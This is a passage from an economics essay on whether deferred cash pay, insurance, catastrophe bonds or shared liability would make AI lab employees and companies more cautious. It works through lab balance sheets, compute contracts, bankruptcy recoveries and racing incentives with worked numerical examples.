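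### Proposals to make labs bear more of the cost

Several recent proposals would make AI companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Friedman would make the other leading labs cover damages that the responsible lab can't pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money in advance and lose it if a specified disaster happens.

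The table applies each proposal to five identical labs, each with $100 million of assets and $60 million of unsecured debts. One of them causes $1 billion of harm. Under shared liability, the other four split the unpaid damages equally.

| Arrangement | $100,000 of deferred cash at the lab that caused the harm | $100,000 of deferred cash at each other lab | Victims' unpaid losses |
|---|---|---|---|
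| None | $9,400 | $100,000 | $906 million |
| Insurance for the full harm | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Catastrophe bond that pays $50 million | $9,900 | $100,000 | $856 million |
| Shared liability | $9,400 | $34,900 | $589 million |

Full insurance protects victims best, but it also removes the employee's financial reason to prevent the disaster, so the incentive has to come from the insurer. A 1 percent yearly chance of $1 billion in damages should cost about $10 million a year to insure. If a $2 million safety measure removed that risk and the insurer cut the premium to match, shareholders would want the measure even if employees held no inside debt. But the insurer must be able to tell whether the measure works, which is hard when the technology is new and there is no record of past disasters.

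Trout accepts that insurance can make its buyers careless, and argues that it reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to limit risk outweigh that carelessness. Insurers can inspect the company, charge more for risky conduct, make the company pay the first part of any loss, or refuse coverage. Trout favors requiring only a few leading developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialized insurer that they jointly own. A lab could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

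If a lab needed this insurance to operate, losing it could bankrupt the lab before it had harmed anyone. The value of employees' deferred pay would then depend on the insurer's judgment of the lab's safety, which would give them a reason to pass inspections. They might make the lab safer, or they might hide problems from the inspector.

In the example, shared liability exposes staff at the other labs, who would lose about two thirds of their claims to deferred cash because of a rival's mistake. It does not affect the deferred cash of staff at the lab that causes the disaster, who have already lost almost everything. Friedman hopes that labs exposed to each other's mistakes would monitor each other and share safety tools. Their staff would have a personal reason to support this, which might offset some of the pressure to race, but few of them could see what was happening inside a rival.

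Friedman would base each lab's share on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power, model size and revenue. These mostly measure a lab's size, so working more carefully would do little to reduce its employees' exposure. Friedman also considers making the other labs pay before the responsible one has run out of money, because its collapse might set back safety work or hand its staff and technology to someone less scrupulous. The people who caused the disaster could then keep their deferred cash, unless their contracts canceled it, as the Squam Lake plan would have done for bankers after a rescue.

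Catastrophe bonds would start out too small to change much. A lab would pay investors 10 to 14 percent a year on money held in a separate fund, which would pay out if the disaster occurred. AI Frontiers estimates that five labs paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of coverage. The upper figure is 0.4 percent of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The plan would also charge labs with poor safety ratings more, but even doubling a $10 million bill would not worry the creditors of a company as large as Anthropic.

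Both insurance and shared liability depend on the courts. As Friedman acknowledges, labs have little to fear from sharing unpaid damages if judges rarely find any lab liable. Lawsuits are also slow, so a payment deferred for five years may reach the employee before a court decides who was responsible.

A catastrophe bond can avoid that delay by paying out on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more resources than a set limit. A lab could tie part of its staff's deferred pay to the value of its catastrophe bond instead of its ordinary debt. Staff would then lose money when the event happened, even if the lab could still pay its bills. But they might also be the first to notice the event, and would have a reason not to report it.

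## AI lab finances: which events would reduce the value of a deferred claim

Plain deferred cash loses value only if the lab can't pay its debts, so the risk depends on how much money the lab has and which bills it must pay. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken on little conventional debt. But both plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, and Anthropic must pay for much of it even if it lacks the customers to use it. A long contract for computing power therefore works much like a debt. If a lab failed, its suppliers would compete with its staff for whatever was left.

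### What the labs have and owe

Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). In November, its IPO raised about $91.6 billion, and seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26.0 billion of its shares (Anthropic, 2026). Together, these amounts total about $250 billion, before fees and anything the company has earned or spent since September. The offer price valued the whole company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026).

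Anthropic's ordinary debts are tiny by comparison. *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”* (董, 2026) reports that in June the company owed $6.2 billion, all of it to Amazon in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Mowshowitz regards Anthropic's convertible notes as already converted in practice.

Anthropic could soon owe much more, because it has the option to borrow another $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the largest of these arrangements, in which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9 percent annual interest, or 13 percent if issued while a breach is in effect, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. After five years, a $1 billion note would grow to $1.56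 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so that money may be unavailable when Anthropic needs it most.

The compute contracts are far larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of that total is due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The total excludes additional Google chips for 2028 to 2031, which Sean puts at $125 billion to $150 billion.

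Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, equal to roughly 1 percent of its commitments. Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet those commitments.

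Less is known about OpenAI because it has not published a prospectus. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no debt in June 2026. But in 2025 it spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). The compute target it gave investors rose from $600 billion in February to $856 billion by July, with a projected cash burn of $278 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In November it was reportedly raising $11 billion, about 4 percent of that projected burn, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The value of a five-year pay promise from OpenAI would therefore depend heavily on whether investors keep funding the company.

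Researchers at Google DeepMind or in Meta's AI groups would have a much safer claim, as long as the parent company owed them the money. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, so its AI research could fail completely without endangering anyone's deferred pay. A promise from a subsidiary alone would be riskier, because a parent company isn't automatically liable for its subsidiaries' debts, though Alphabet would probably pay anyway to keep its researchers. Plain deferred cash would therefore do little to make these employees cautious.

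### How compute contracts could put deferred pay at risk

Suppose a lab is worth $1,000 billion and owes its staff $5 billion in deferred pay and almost nothing to anyone else. If an incident halves the lab's value, its shares lose 50 percent, but the deferred pay loses nothing because the lab is still worth 100 times what it owes. The lab's value would have to fall by more than 99.5 percent before staff lost any deferred pay.

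Now suppose the lab has also agreed to buy $800 billion of computing power over many years. Its business collapses, and it has $300 billion of assets left. If the suppliers can claim the full $800 billion and rank equally with the staff, everyone gets the same fraction:

recovery rate = 300 / (800 + 5) = 37 percent

An engineer with $100,000 of deferred cash would receive about $37,000. That amount depends almost entirely on how much of the $800 billion the suppliers can claim.

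| Compute contracts that become claims | Recovery rate | Paid on $100,000 of deferred cash |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 100% | $100,000 |
| $400 billion | 74% | $74,000 |
| $560 billion | 53% | $53,000 |
| $800 billion | 37% | $37,000 |

Staff lose nothing until the suppliers' claims exceed $295 billion. Beyond that point, deferred pay that had looked completely safe becomes risky quite quickly.

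### How far Anthropic can cancel its contracts

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examines seven compute agreements worth $630 billion in Anthropic's first public filing and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent of them by value. Applying that percentage to the $800 billion in the example gives the table's third row. Terms vary between agreements, as four large contracts show. The terms of the first three come from Sean's article, and the SpaceX terms, as of May 2026, come from SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026).

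| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Way out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Must pay the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month | May 2029 | Either side can end it with 90 days' notice |

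Leaving the SpaceX deal would cost Anthropic about three months' payments, or $3.75 billion. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, more than all the cash it has after its listing.

Even a contract that Anthropic can't cancel may produce a claim well below its face value. A bankrupt American company can generally walk away from a contract, which leaves the supplier with an unsecured claim for its losses. The supplier's loss is usually smaller than the price of the contract, because it can rent the same computers to someone else and avoid the cost of any it hasn't built:

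supplier's claim = unpaid price − income from other customers − costs avoided

If suppliers in the example could rent out the capacity for 80 percent of the original price, they would lose $160 billion and the staff would recover their claims in full. At 20 percent, suppliers would lose $640 billion and the staff would recover 47 percent of their claims. Staff at a failed lab therefore recover much more if other labs still want its computers.

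It's hard to say how a court would treat Anthropic's actual contracts, partly because Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed. The suppliers might argue that a minimum payment is a debt in its own right and shouldn't shrink if they find another customer. Bankruptcy law caps a landlord's claim for future rent on a building, but that cap wouldn't apply to claims for cloud services or rented chips.

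Suppliers' losses would also depend on when Anthropic failed. By the end of June, the company had signed leases worth $321 billion that had not yet started, up from about $50 billion six months earlier. Suppliers could avoid much of the cost if Anthropic failed before they had built that capacity, but a failure in 2030 could leave them with finished data centers and no one paying for them.

Some lenders may also be repaid before the staff. Anthropic has a $15 billion credit line secured on collateral. The lenders will release the collateral only if at least two of the main rating agencies rate the company's debt as relatively safe. A struggling company often borrows everything it can before it files for bankruptcy. In the example, repaying a $15 billion secured loan first would cut the staff's recovery only from 37 to 35 percent.

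### How long Anthropic's money would last

Anthropic's cash gives it years to respond to bad news. The table shows estimates of when the cash would run out if revenue changed suddenly and then stayed at the new level. The estimates start from $250 billion in cash at the beginning of October 2026 and spread the compute payments evenly within each reported period. They also assume $20 billion a year of other costs, which is roughly what the third-quarter results imply. They exclude new borrowing, share sales and canceled contracts.

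| Yearly revenue from October 2026 | When the cash runs out |
|---|---|
| $136 billion (double the third-quarter pace) | Not before 2031 |
| $68 billion (the third-quarter pace) | Around the end of 2030 |
| $34 billion (half that pace) | Summer 2029 |
| Nothing | Late 2028 |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 47 percent higher than the previous quarter's, so flat revenue would be a sharp reversal. A company worth $1.5 trillion could also raise more money well before it ran short. Still, the table supports Anthropic's statement that it needs to grow, because the compute payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030, far more than its current revenue.

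These dates also affect how long a lab should defer pay. If every customer left at once, the cash would run out at about the time a two-year promise made in December 2026 fell due, so any slower decline would pose little risk to its holder. A five-year promise would fall due in December 2031, after the period in which flat revenue could exhaust the cash. It would expose staff to real risk, but they would also discount it more heavily.

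EconoTimes also reports that Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that, to limit the danger of buying too much computing power, Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Taken literally, that leaves about a one in ten chance that demand will be lower than planned. The chance of default would be smaller, because the company would still have its cash and could raise more. But if its forecasts were too optimistic, the risk would be higher than its managers believe.

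### What different events would do to shares and deferred pay

An industry-wide slump would be the most dangerous event for deferred pay. Customers would spend less on AI, investors would be less willing to lend or buy shares, and suppliers would struggle to find other customers for their computers. The lab would be more likely to fail, and its staff would recover less if it did. OpenAI would probably be especially vulnerable because it plans to spend so much more than it earns. Most employees could do nothing to prevent a slump, but leaders worried about deferred pay could sign fewer compute contracts. Labs need that capacity to train more powerful models, so this is one of the clearer ways a creditor's caution might slow AI development.

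A costly accident at one lab would hurt shareholders long before it hurt creditors. If Anthropic had to pay $50 billion in damages, it would use up a fifth of its cash and could still pay its staff in full. It would be in more danger if the accident drove customers away, because most of them can leave quickly. But rivals might then want its unused computing capacity, which would limit the suppliers' claims. A worse accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, which Trout compares to the effect of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Rivals would then have less use for the spare capacity. Harm far larger than the lab could pay for would wipe out nearly all the deferred pay.

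The effect of a government halt would depend on what it stopped and for how long. A ban on training new models would leave current sales intact at first, but a ban on selling AI services would end most of the lab's income while its compute bills continued, unless its contracts excused it from paying. Even then, Anthropic could survive a halt of several months. A ban lasting years and covering every lab would be much worse, because nobody would want the idle computers. Staff with deferred pay would have a reason both to avoid conduct that might provoke such a ban and to lobby against it.

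Deferred pay differs most usefully from shares when a lab voluntarily pauses training. If Anthropic stopped training for three months but continued to serve customers, it would owe its suppliers about $18 billion over those months. Much of that would pay for idle capacity, since research took about four fifths of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. But $18 billion is only 7 percent of its cash. If the share price fell 20 percent because investors feared that rivals would catch up, an employee would lose $20,000 on $100,000 of shares but nothing on $100,000 of deferred cash. A pause of two or three years could threaten both the shares and the deferred cash.

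If a rival took the lead, the lab's share price would fall quickly, but the threat to deferred pay would grow slowly. Some customers would move to the better model, and the lab might have to cut prices to keep the rest, while its compute bills stayed the same. But the winning lab would probably need more computing power, so the losing lab's suppliers could rent their capacity to it and would then claim less if the losing lab went bankrupt. The rival might also buy the lab and take over its debts.

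| Event | Shares | Plain deferred cash |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide slump | Large, immediate loss | Greatest danger, with low recovery |
| Costly accident at one lab | Loss | No loss unless damages or lost customers bankrupt the lab |
| Government halt of a few months | Loss | Probably no loss |
| Government halt of several years | Very large loss | Serious danger, with low recovery if it covers every lab |
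| Voluntary pause of three months | Possible loss | No loss |
| Rival's lasting lead | Large loss | Slow-growing danger, with higher recovery |

### Whether creditors would want the lab to race

If falling behind is the most likely way for a lab to fail, employees with deferred pay may want it to move faster. Anthropic's account of its business supports this worry. According to Mowshowitz, the company's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it told investors that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic won't slow down by itself, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. An employee who believed this and cared only about being paid in 2031 might urge colleagues to hurry.

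A prospectus is a poor guide to how likely each risk is, because companies list almost everything that could go wrong to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Trout makes a related argument about the whole industry. Trout describes the race for market share as existential and says a company's wish to survive is one of the things that can distort how much care it takes.

Whether a creditor favors speed depends on how likely each kind of failure is and how much the creditor would recover. Suppose moving faster cuts the chance that the lab fails because it falls behind from 6 to 3 percent, but raises the chance that it fails after an accident or a government halt from 1 to 2 percent. The table shows the average effect on $100,000 of deferred cash under two assumptions about recovery. The 92 percent figure is what staff in the earlier example would recover if suppliers could rent out their capacity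 for 60 percent of the contract price.

| | Recovery of 37% from any failure | Recovery of 92% after falling behind, 37% after an accident or halt |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a lower chance of falling behind | $1,890 | $240 |
| Loss from a higher chance of an accident or halt | $630 | $630 |
| Choice that protects deferred cash | Speed | Caution |

Shareholders would prefer speed in both columns, because they lose everything in any bankruptcy and moving faster makes bankruptcy less likely overall. They would also gain if the lab took the lead, while holders of deferred cash would not. Replacing shares with deferred cash should therefore weaken staff's wish to race, though it may not remove it. Adding deferred cash to the same shares could strengthen that wish if staff expected to recover little of the cash after the lab fell behind.

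The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) helps show how much the prize for winning might matter. Several labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but moving faster also raises the chance of a catastrophe that destroys every lab's stake. In the main example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule that bound all three would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast.

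Gan measures each lab's hurry by how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before the lab will accept it. For the racing labs, the figure is 8.3 percent a month. When the total danger is small, 1 percent on this scale is close to a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Impatience accounts for only 0.75 points of this, even after allowing for each lab's neglect of the danger it creates for the others. The remaining 7.55 points come from the contest for the prize. Gan inferred the strength of this contest by assuming that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then calculating how strong the contest would have to be to explain that choice.

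Deferred cash gives its holder no share of the prize, so it removes this motive for speed as long as the lab can lose the race and still pay its debts. If losing means bankruptcy, the motive returns, because the holder needs the lab to win or at least keep up. This suggests that deferred cash could make staff care less about winning at a lab with modest compute commitments, but not at one that must grow quickly to pay its suppliers. Gan's model can't show how often losing would lead to bankruptcy, because its labs have no debts and can't go bankrupt.

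The model also suggests that one lab would achieve little by changing its pay alone. When one of Gan's labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. Removing the contest for all the labs has a far larger effect. If this is done before each lab takes account of the full danger it creates, it closes more than 90 percent of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and a common rule. It closes less if done afterward, and the average for the two orders is 65 percent. That average falls to 44 percent if the starting chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75.

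One answer to the worry about racing is that other causes of failure may become more likely as AI becomes more capable. Gan's main example assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the last 3 of the 18 months, so the average monthly danger is 15 times as high in those months as in the first 15. If real accidents and government halts followed a similar pattern, the main threat to deferred pay might shift from falling behind today to an accident later. The same contract would then encourage more caution as the technology became more dangerous.

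This answer is plausible but incomplete. The catastrophe in Gan's model destroys every lab's stake, and anyone who expected one would have much stronger reasons to slow down than the loss of deferred pay. Deferred pay matters more for smaller accidents that could bankrupt one lab. Nobody knows whether those will become more common as quickly, or whether governments would respond by closing labs. Until they do, an employee owed deferred pay by a lab with large compute bills may have good financial reasons to favor speed.

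### Pay tied to bond prices

If a well-funded lab got into trouble, bond-linked pay would lose value years before the lab ran out of money, but a suitable bond is hard to find. Anthropic has no well-known ordinary bonds, and it has financed many of its chips through separate companies that borrow money, buy the chips and rent them to the lab. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026) describes a $35 billion deal of this kind. Broadcom backs most of the debt, but investors in about $4.4 billion of junior debt depend on Anthropic's ability to pay. They receive about 8.5 percent a year, compared with 5.75 percent on the senior debt.

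The gap of 2.75 percentage points gives a rough idea of how risky investors thought Anthropic was. If they expected to recover 37 percent after a default, the implied yearly chance of default is:

2.75 / (1 − 0.37) = 4.4 percent

That adds up to about 20 percent over five years. The true chance is probably much lower, because investors also demand extra interest for taking risks and for holding debt that is hard to sell. They also set this price before the stock market listing nearly doubled Anthropic's cash.

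In June, the small agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, the level at which many insurers and pension funds are willing to lend. Fund managers expected a BB rating after the listing, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* that bankers for both companies have been pushing for investment-grade ratings. If the labs sell ordinary bonds, they could tie pay to those bonds instead.

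The table shows how news might change the value of a bond-linked promise. It starts with a bond that will pay $100,000 in five years and yields 8.5 percent. The later yields are hypothetical.

| News | Yield | Value of the promise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | $66,500 | |
| An incident halves the share price, but the lab has plenty of cash | 10% | $62,100 | −7% |
| Investors begin to fear a default | 15% | $49,700 | −25% |
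| Agencies rate the lab investment grade | 6.5% | $73,000 | +10% |

After the incident, a shareholder has lost 50 percent, the holder of the bond-linked promise 7 percent, and the holder of plain deferred cash nothing. The bond-linked promise can also gain value, because a mediocre credit rating can improve. The promise's holder has reason to want steadier revenue and fewer compute contracts, but also faster growth if investors think growth makes the debt safer.

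Bond prices also move for reasons unrelated to how carefully a lab behaves. SpaceX sold $25 billion of investment-grade bonds in June 2026, and their price fell soon afterwards. A lab could partly correct for such moves by tying pay to the gap between its bond yield and those of similar companies. That would protect staff from a general rise in interest rates or a slump that hit every lab, but it would also give them a reason to want their rivals to get into trouble.

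Because bond-linked pay reacts early to investor sentiment, it could penalize staff for safety precautions that investors dislike. If a lab announced a three-month pause and investors worried about lost customers, its bonds and any pay linked to them would lose value, while plain deferred cash would keep its full value. Malus tied to specific safety failures would avoid this problem.

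## AI lab employees: how far such pay could shift their preferences

How much a deferred claim affects an employee's choices depends mostly on how many shares they own. Suppose staff at a lab can race, for example by shortening the tests before a release. Racing raises the chance of default by d and, if the lab survives, raises the value of its shares by a fraction g. An employee holds shares worth E and deferred cash worth D in today's money. A default makes the shares worthless and leaves the employee with a fraction R of the deferred cash.

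If the lab would otherwise be sure to survive, an employee who cares only about the average outcome will favor racing when:

(1 − d) × [E × (1 + g) + D] + d × R × D > E + D

The left side is the employee's average wealth with racing and the right side is their wealth without it. Most of the terms in D cancel, leaving only the average loss on the claim, d × (1 − R) × D. Dividing by E and rearranging gives the smallest rise in the share price that makes racing worthwhile:

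g > d × [1 + (1 − R) × D/E] / (1 − d)

When d is small, dividing by 1 − d changes almost nothing, so the hurdle is roughly:

d × [1 + (1 − R) × D/E]

The 1 inside the brackets is the caution the employee already has as a shareholder. The rest is what the deferred cash adds.

An employee might hold $44 million of shares, the crude average that EconoTimes calculated for Anthropic, and $2 million of deferred cash. If racing adds 1 percentage point to the chance of default and recovery is 37 percent, as in the earlier example of a lab with large compute contracts, racing costs the employee an average of $440,000 through the shares and $12,600 through the deferred cash. The deferred cash therefore raises the hurdle from 1 percent to about 1.03 percent.

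| Employee | Shares | Deferred cash | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founder | $20 billion | $2 million | 1.0001% |
| Average Anthropic employee | $44 million | $2 million | 1.03% |
| The same employee with equal amounts | $44 million | $44 million | 1.63% |
| Employee with fewer shares | $10 million | $2 million | 1.13% |
| Recent hire | $1.5 million | $500,000 | 1.21% |
| Recent hire with a large deferred award | $1.5 million | $2 million | 1.84% |

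The fourth row may be closer to a typical Anthropic employee than the second, since by one estimate, up to 2,800 of its staff have more than $10 million. The recent hire's shares are worth about one year of average stock pay at OpenAI.

An extra 0.03 percentage points is trivial for the average employee. By comparison, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares fell 1.4 percent on 23 November alone. Even if staff expected to recover nothing in a default, the average employee's hurdle would rise only to 1.05 percent. If the lab already had a 20 percent chance of failing, every hurdle in the table would be about a quarter higher, but deferred cash would still account for the same small part of each.

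Doubling the average employee's hurdle would take about $70 million of deferred cash, or roughly $370 billion for the whole staff. That is far more than the approximately $250 billion Anthropic has after its listing. Promises on that scale would also make the company more likely to default.

Deferred pay would make employees slightly more willing to race if racing made default less likely, as it might at a lab that must grow quickly to pay its suppliers. With d at minus 1 percent in the formula, the average employee would accept a fall of about 1 percent in the share price to race. Adding $2 million of deferred cash would raise that to about 1.03 percent.

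### Adding deferred cash or replacing shares

Replacing shares with deferred cash would shift employees' preferences more than adding deferred cash on top of their shares. Suppose racing would raise the share price by 5 percent if the lab survived and add 1 percentage point to the chance of default. The table shows what the recent hire would gain from racing on average.

| What the recent hire holds | Average gain from racing |
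|---|---|
| $1.5 million of shares | $59,250 |
| $1.5 million of shares and $500,000 of deferred cash | $56,100 |
| $1 million of shares and $500,000 of deferred cash | $36,350 |
| $1 million of shares and $500,000 of ordinary cash | $39,500 |

Replacing a third of the shares with deferred cash cuts the gain by 39 percent, but paying the same sum immediately would cut it by 33 percent. Most of the reduction comes from holding fewer shares, so a lab that wants staff to care less about winning can achieve most of this effect without making them creditors, by replacing some of their shares with ordinary salary.

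### Employees who dislike risk

Most people would give a small chance of losing nearly everything more weight than its effect on their average wealth. A common model of risk aversion assumes that people care about percentage changes in their wealth, so halving it hurts as much as doubling it pleases. Under this model, an employee compares the average logarithm of their wealth with and without racing.

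The next table applies that model to two employees, again with a 1 percent chance of default and 37 percent recovery. The wealthier one has $44 million of shares and $1 million of savings, and could receive $2 million of extra pay. The recent hire has $1.5 million of shares and $200,000 of savings, and could receive $500,000 of extra pay.

| Extra pay | Hurdle for the wealthier employee | Hurdle for the recent hire |
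|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Cash now, which the employee saves | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Deferred cash | 3.6% | 2.6% |

Both employees are much more cautious than the simple formula implies, mainly because a default would destroy their shares. Deferring the extra pay also matters more than before, raising the wealthier employee's hurdle by 0.6 points compared with paying the same sum now.

But the wealthier employee becomes more willing to take risks than with no extra pay, because the $740,000 that would survive a default is a cushion for someone with only $1 million elsewhere. So a lab that wants cautious employees should defer money it would have paid anyway. Adding deferred cash to an existing package may partly insure the employee against the lab's failure.

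These effects shrink as employees sell shares and build up other savings. If the wealthier employee had $10 million elsewhere, the hurdle would be 2.11 percent with no extra pay and 2.14 percent with the deferred cash. The model also ignores future earnings, so the table overstates how much a default would hurt an AI researcher who could find another well-paid job within weeks.

### Who could act on the caution

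Executives have the most influence over whether a lab survives, because they choose its strategy, compute contracts and how it raises money. They are also the easiest to include in a deferred pay plan under US pension law. But Anthropic's founders own so much stock that a normal award would barely shift their preferences. Raising a founder's hurdle from 1 percent to 1.1 percent would take about $3.2 billion of deferred cash. An executive recently hired from outside, with far fewer shares, would be a better candidate.

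According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders also has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Other employees receive a class of stock that lets them vote only on certain limited matters, which probably don't include the timing of a particular release.

People who approve launches have less power over the company but a direct say in particular risks. Suppose an approver with $10 million of shares can release a model a month early, which would raise the share price by 0.5 percent if all went well but add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of default. The approver would gain about $40,000 on average through the shares. A $2 million deferred claim would reduce that average gain by $1,260, and the claim would have to be about $63 million to reverse the choice.

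If the approver had no shares, the hurdle would be infinite, since racing would bring only a risk of loss. Removing the shares would take away a strong reason to release early, but the deferred cash would give the approver only a weak reason to wait. The average loss from racing would still be just $1,260, which a modest launch bonus or the wish to keep impatient colleagues happy could easily outweigh.

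Safety staff mostly advise other people, so their pay matters only if those people take their advice. For safety staff too, whether they are paid in shares or cash matters more than when they are paid.

Ordinary engineers each face a free-rider problem, but they have real power as a group because a lab can't easily replace most of its technical staff. Deferred cash is therefore likely to shift the preferences of recent hires most, and they can influence the lab only by acting together.

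Some staff think racing could kill them, which is a much bigger reason for caution than anything in their contracts. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. By that figure, an employee who thought racing added a 1 percent chance of their own death would count it as a loss of $130,000. The $2 million deferred claim adds $12,600 to that loss. An employee who isn't swayed by the risk to their own life is unlikely to change course because of the deferred pay.

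### Evidence on whether money moves lab staff

No lab has tested deferred cash on its employees, so the evidence comes from how employees have behaved under other kinds of pay. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman soon returned. The crisis also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

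The timing is consistent with staff protecting their equity, but it doesn't prove that they were. They may also have signed because the board had given them little explanation, many were loyal to Altman, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Once most colleagues had signed, refusing would also have been uncomfortable. The dispute was about who should lead the company, so it is only indirect evidence of how staff would react to a pause.

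If OpenAI had owed these employees deferred cash, leaving for Microsoft would have put that money at risk by making OpenAI's collapse more likely. They would therefore have had more to lose by carrying out their threat to leave. But as creditors, they would also have wanted the crisis to end quickly, and the quickest way to end it was to bring Altman back.

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* seems to be evidence to the contrary. Its 1,171 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), published when the count was slightly lower, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among their employers. Four of Anthropic's seven founders signed, including Dario Amodei, and each of the four had a stake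 that was worth around $20 billion when the company went public four months later.

People with fortunes in AI stock have still publicly supported a slowdown. But signing the statement didn't require anyone to give up shares, and the signatories asked for tools that could slow every company together. A rule that binds all the labs might protect the leading lab's position. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed, commented that no single actor was willing to stop alone. It is unclear from the statement how many signatories would support a pause at their own lab while rivals kept going.

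Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested equity when he resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He had worked there for four months, and the equity would have begun to vest two months later. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Most other researchers who had resigned over safety had worked for years first and had presumably kept their vested stock.

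This shows that the prospect of losing equity doesn't hold everyone. It is little evidence of how common such people are, because nobody hears from those who stayed quiet until their stock vested. Coxon also still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which made the loss easier to bear and left him with a stake in the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, though they agreed about the danger. Money could explain the difference, but so could a belief that one can do more good from inside.

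Anthropic seems to worry about how money influences its staff. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company has asked job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted to answering that they would not be happy. The question may screen out a few people who care mainly about money, but candidates can guess the preferred answer, and some pay for private coaching before their interviews.

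Deferred cash wouldn't fully protect staff in that scenario either, because a company whose stock is worthless usually can't pay its debts in full. The $740,000 recovered on a $2 million claim might help a recent hire, but it would make little difference to someone who had just lost $44 million.

Charitable pledges show that many employees don't want to keep all their wealth. Canelakes reports estimates that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation program and have pledged about $23 billion in stock. The company matches pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees.

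The pledges may also give staff more reason to care about the share price. Suppose an employee with $44 million of shares pledges $10 million at the higher matching rate. The charity receives $40 million and the employee keeps $34 million. If the employee cares as much about the charity's money as about their own, the pledge raises their stake in Anthropic from $44 million to $74 million. The $2 million of deferred cash would then add less than 0.02 percentage points to the 1 percent hurdle.

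Anthropic's own giving works similarly. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company committed 5 percent of its shares to a charitable fund in October 2026, and that its board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. An employee who hopes the fund will do good therefore has an unselfish reason to want a higher valuation. This makes the pledges poor evidence of whether staff would accept a lower share price for the sake of safety, even though they are good evidence of generosity.

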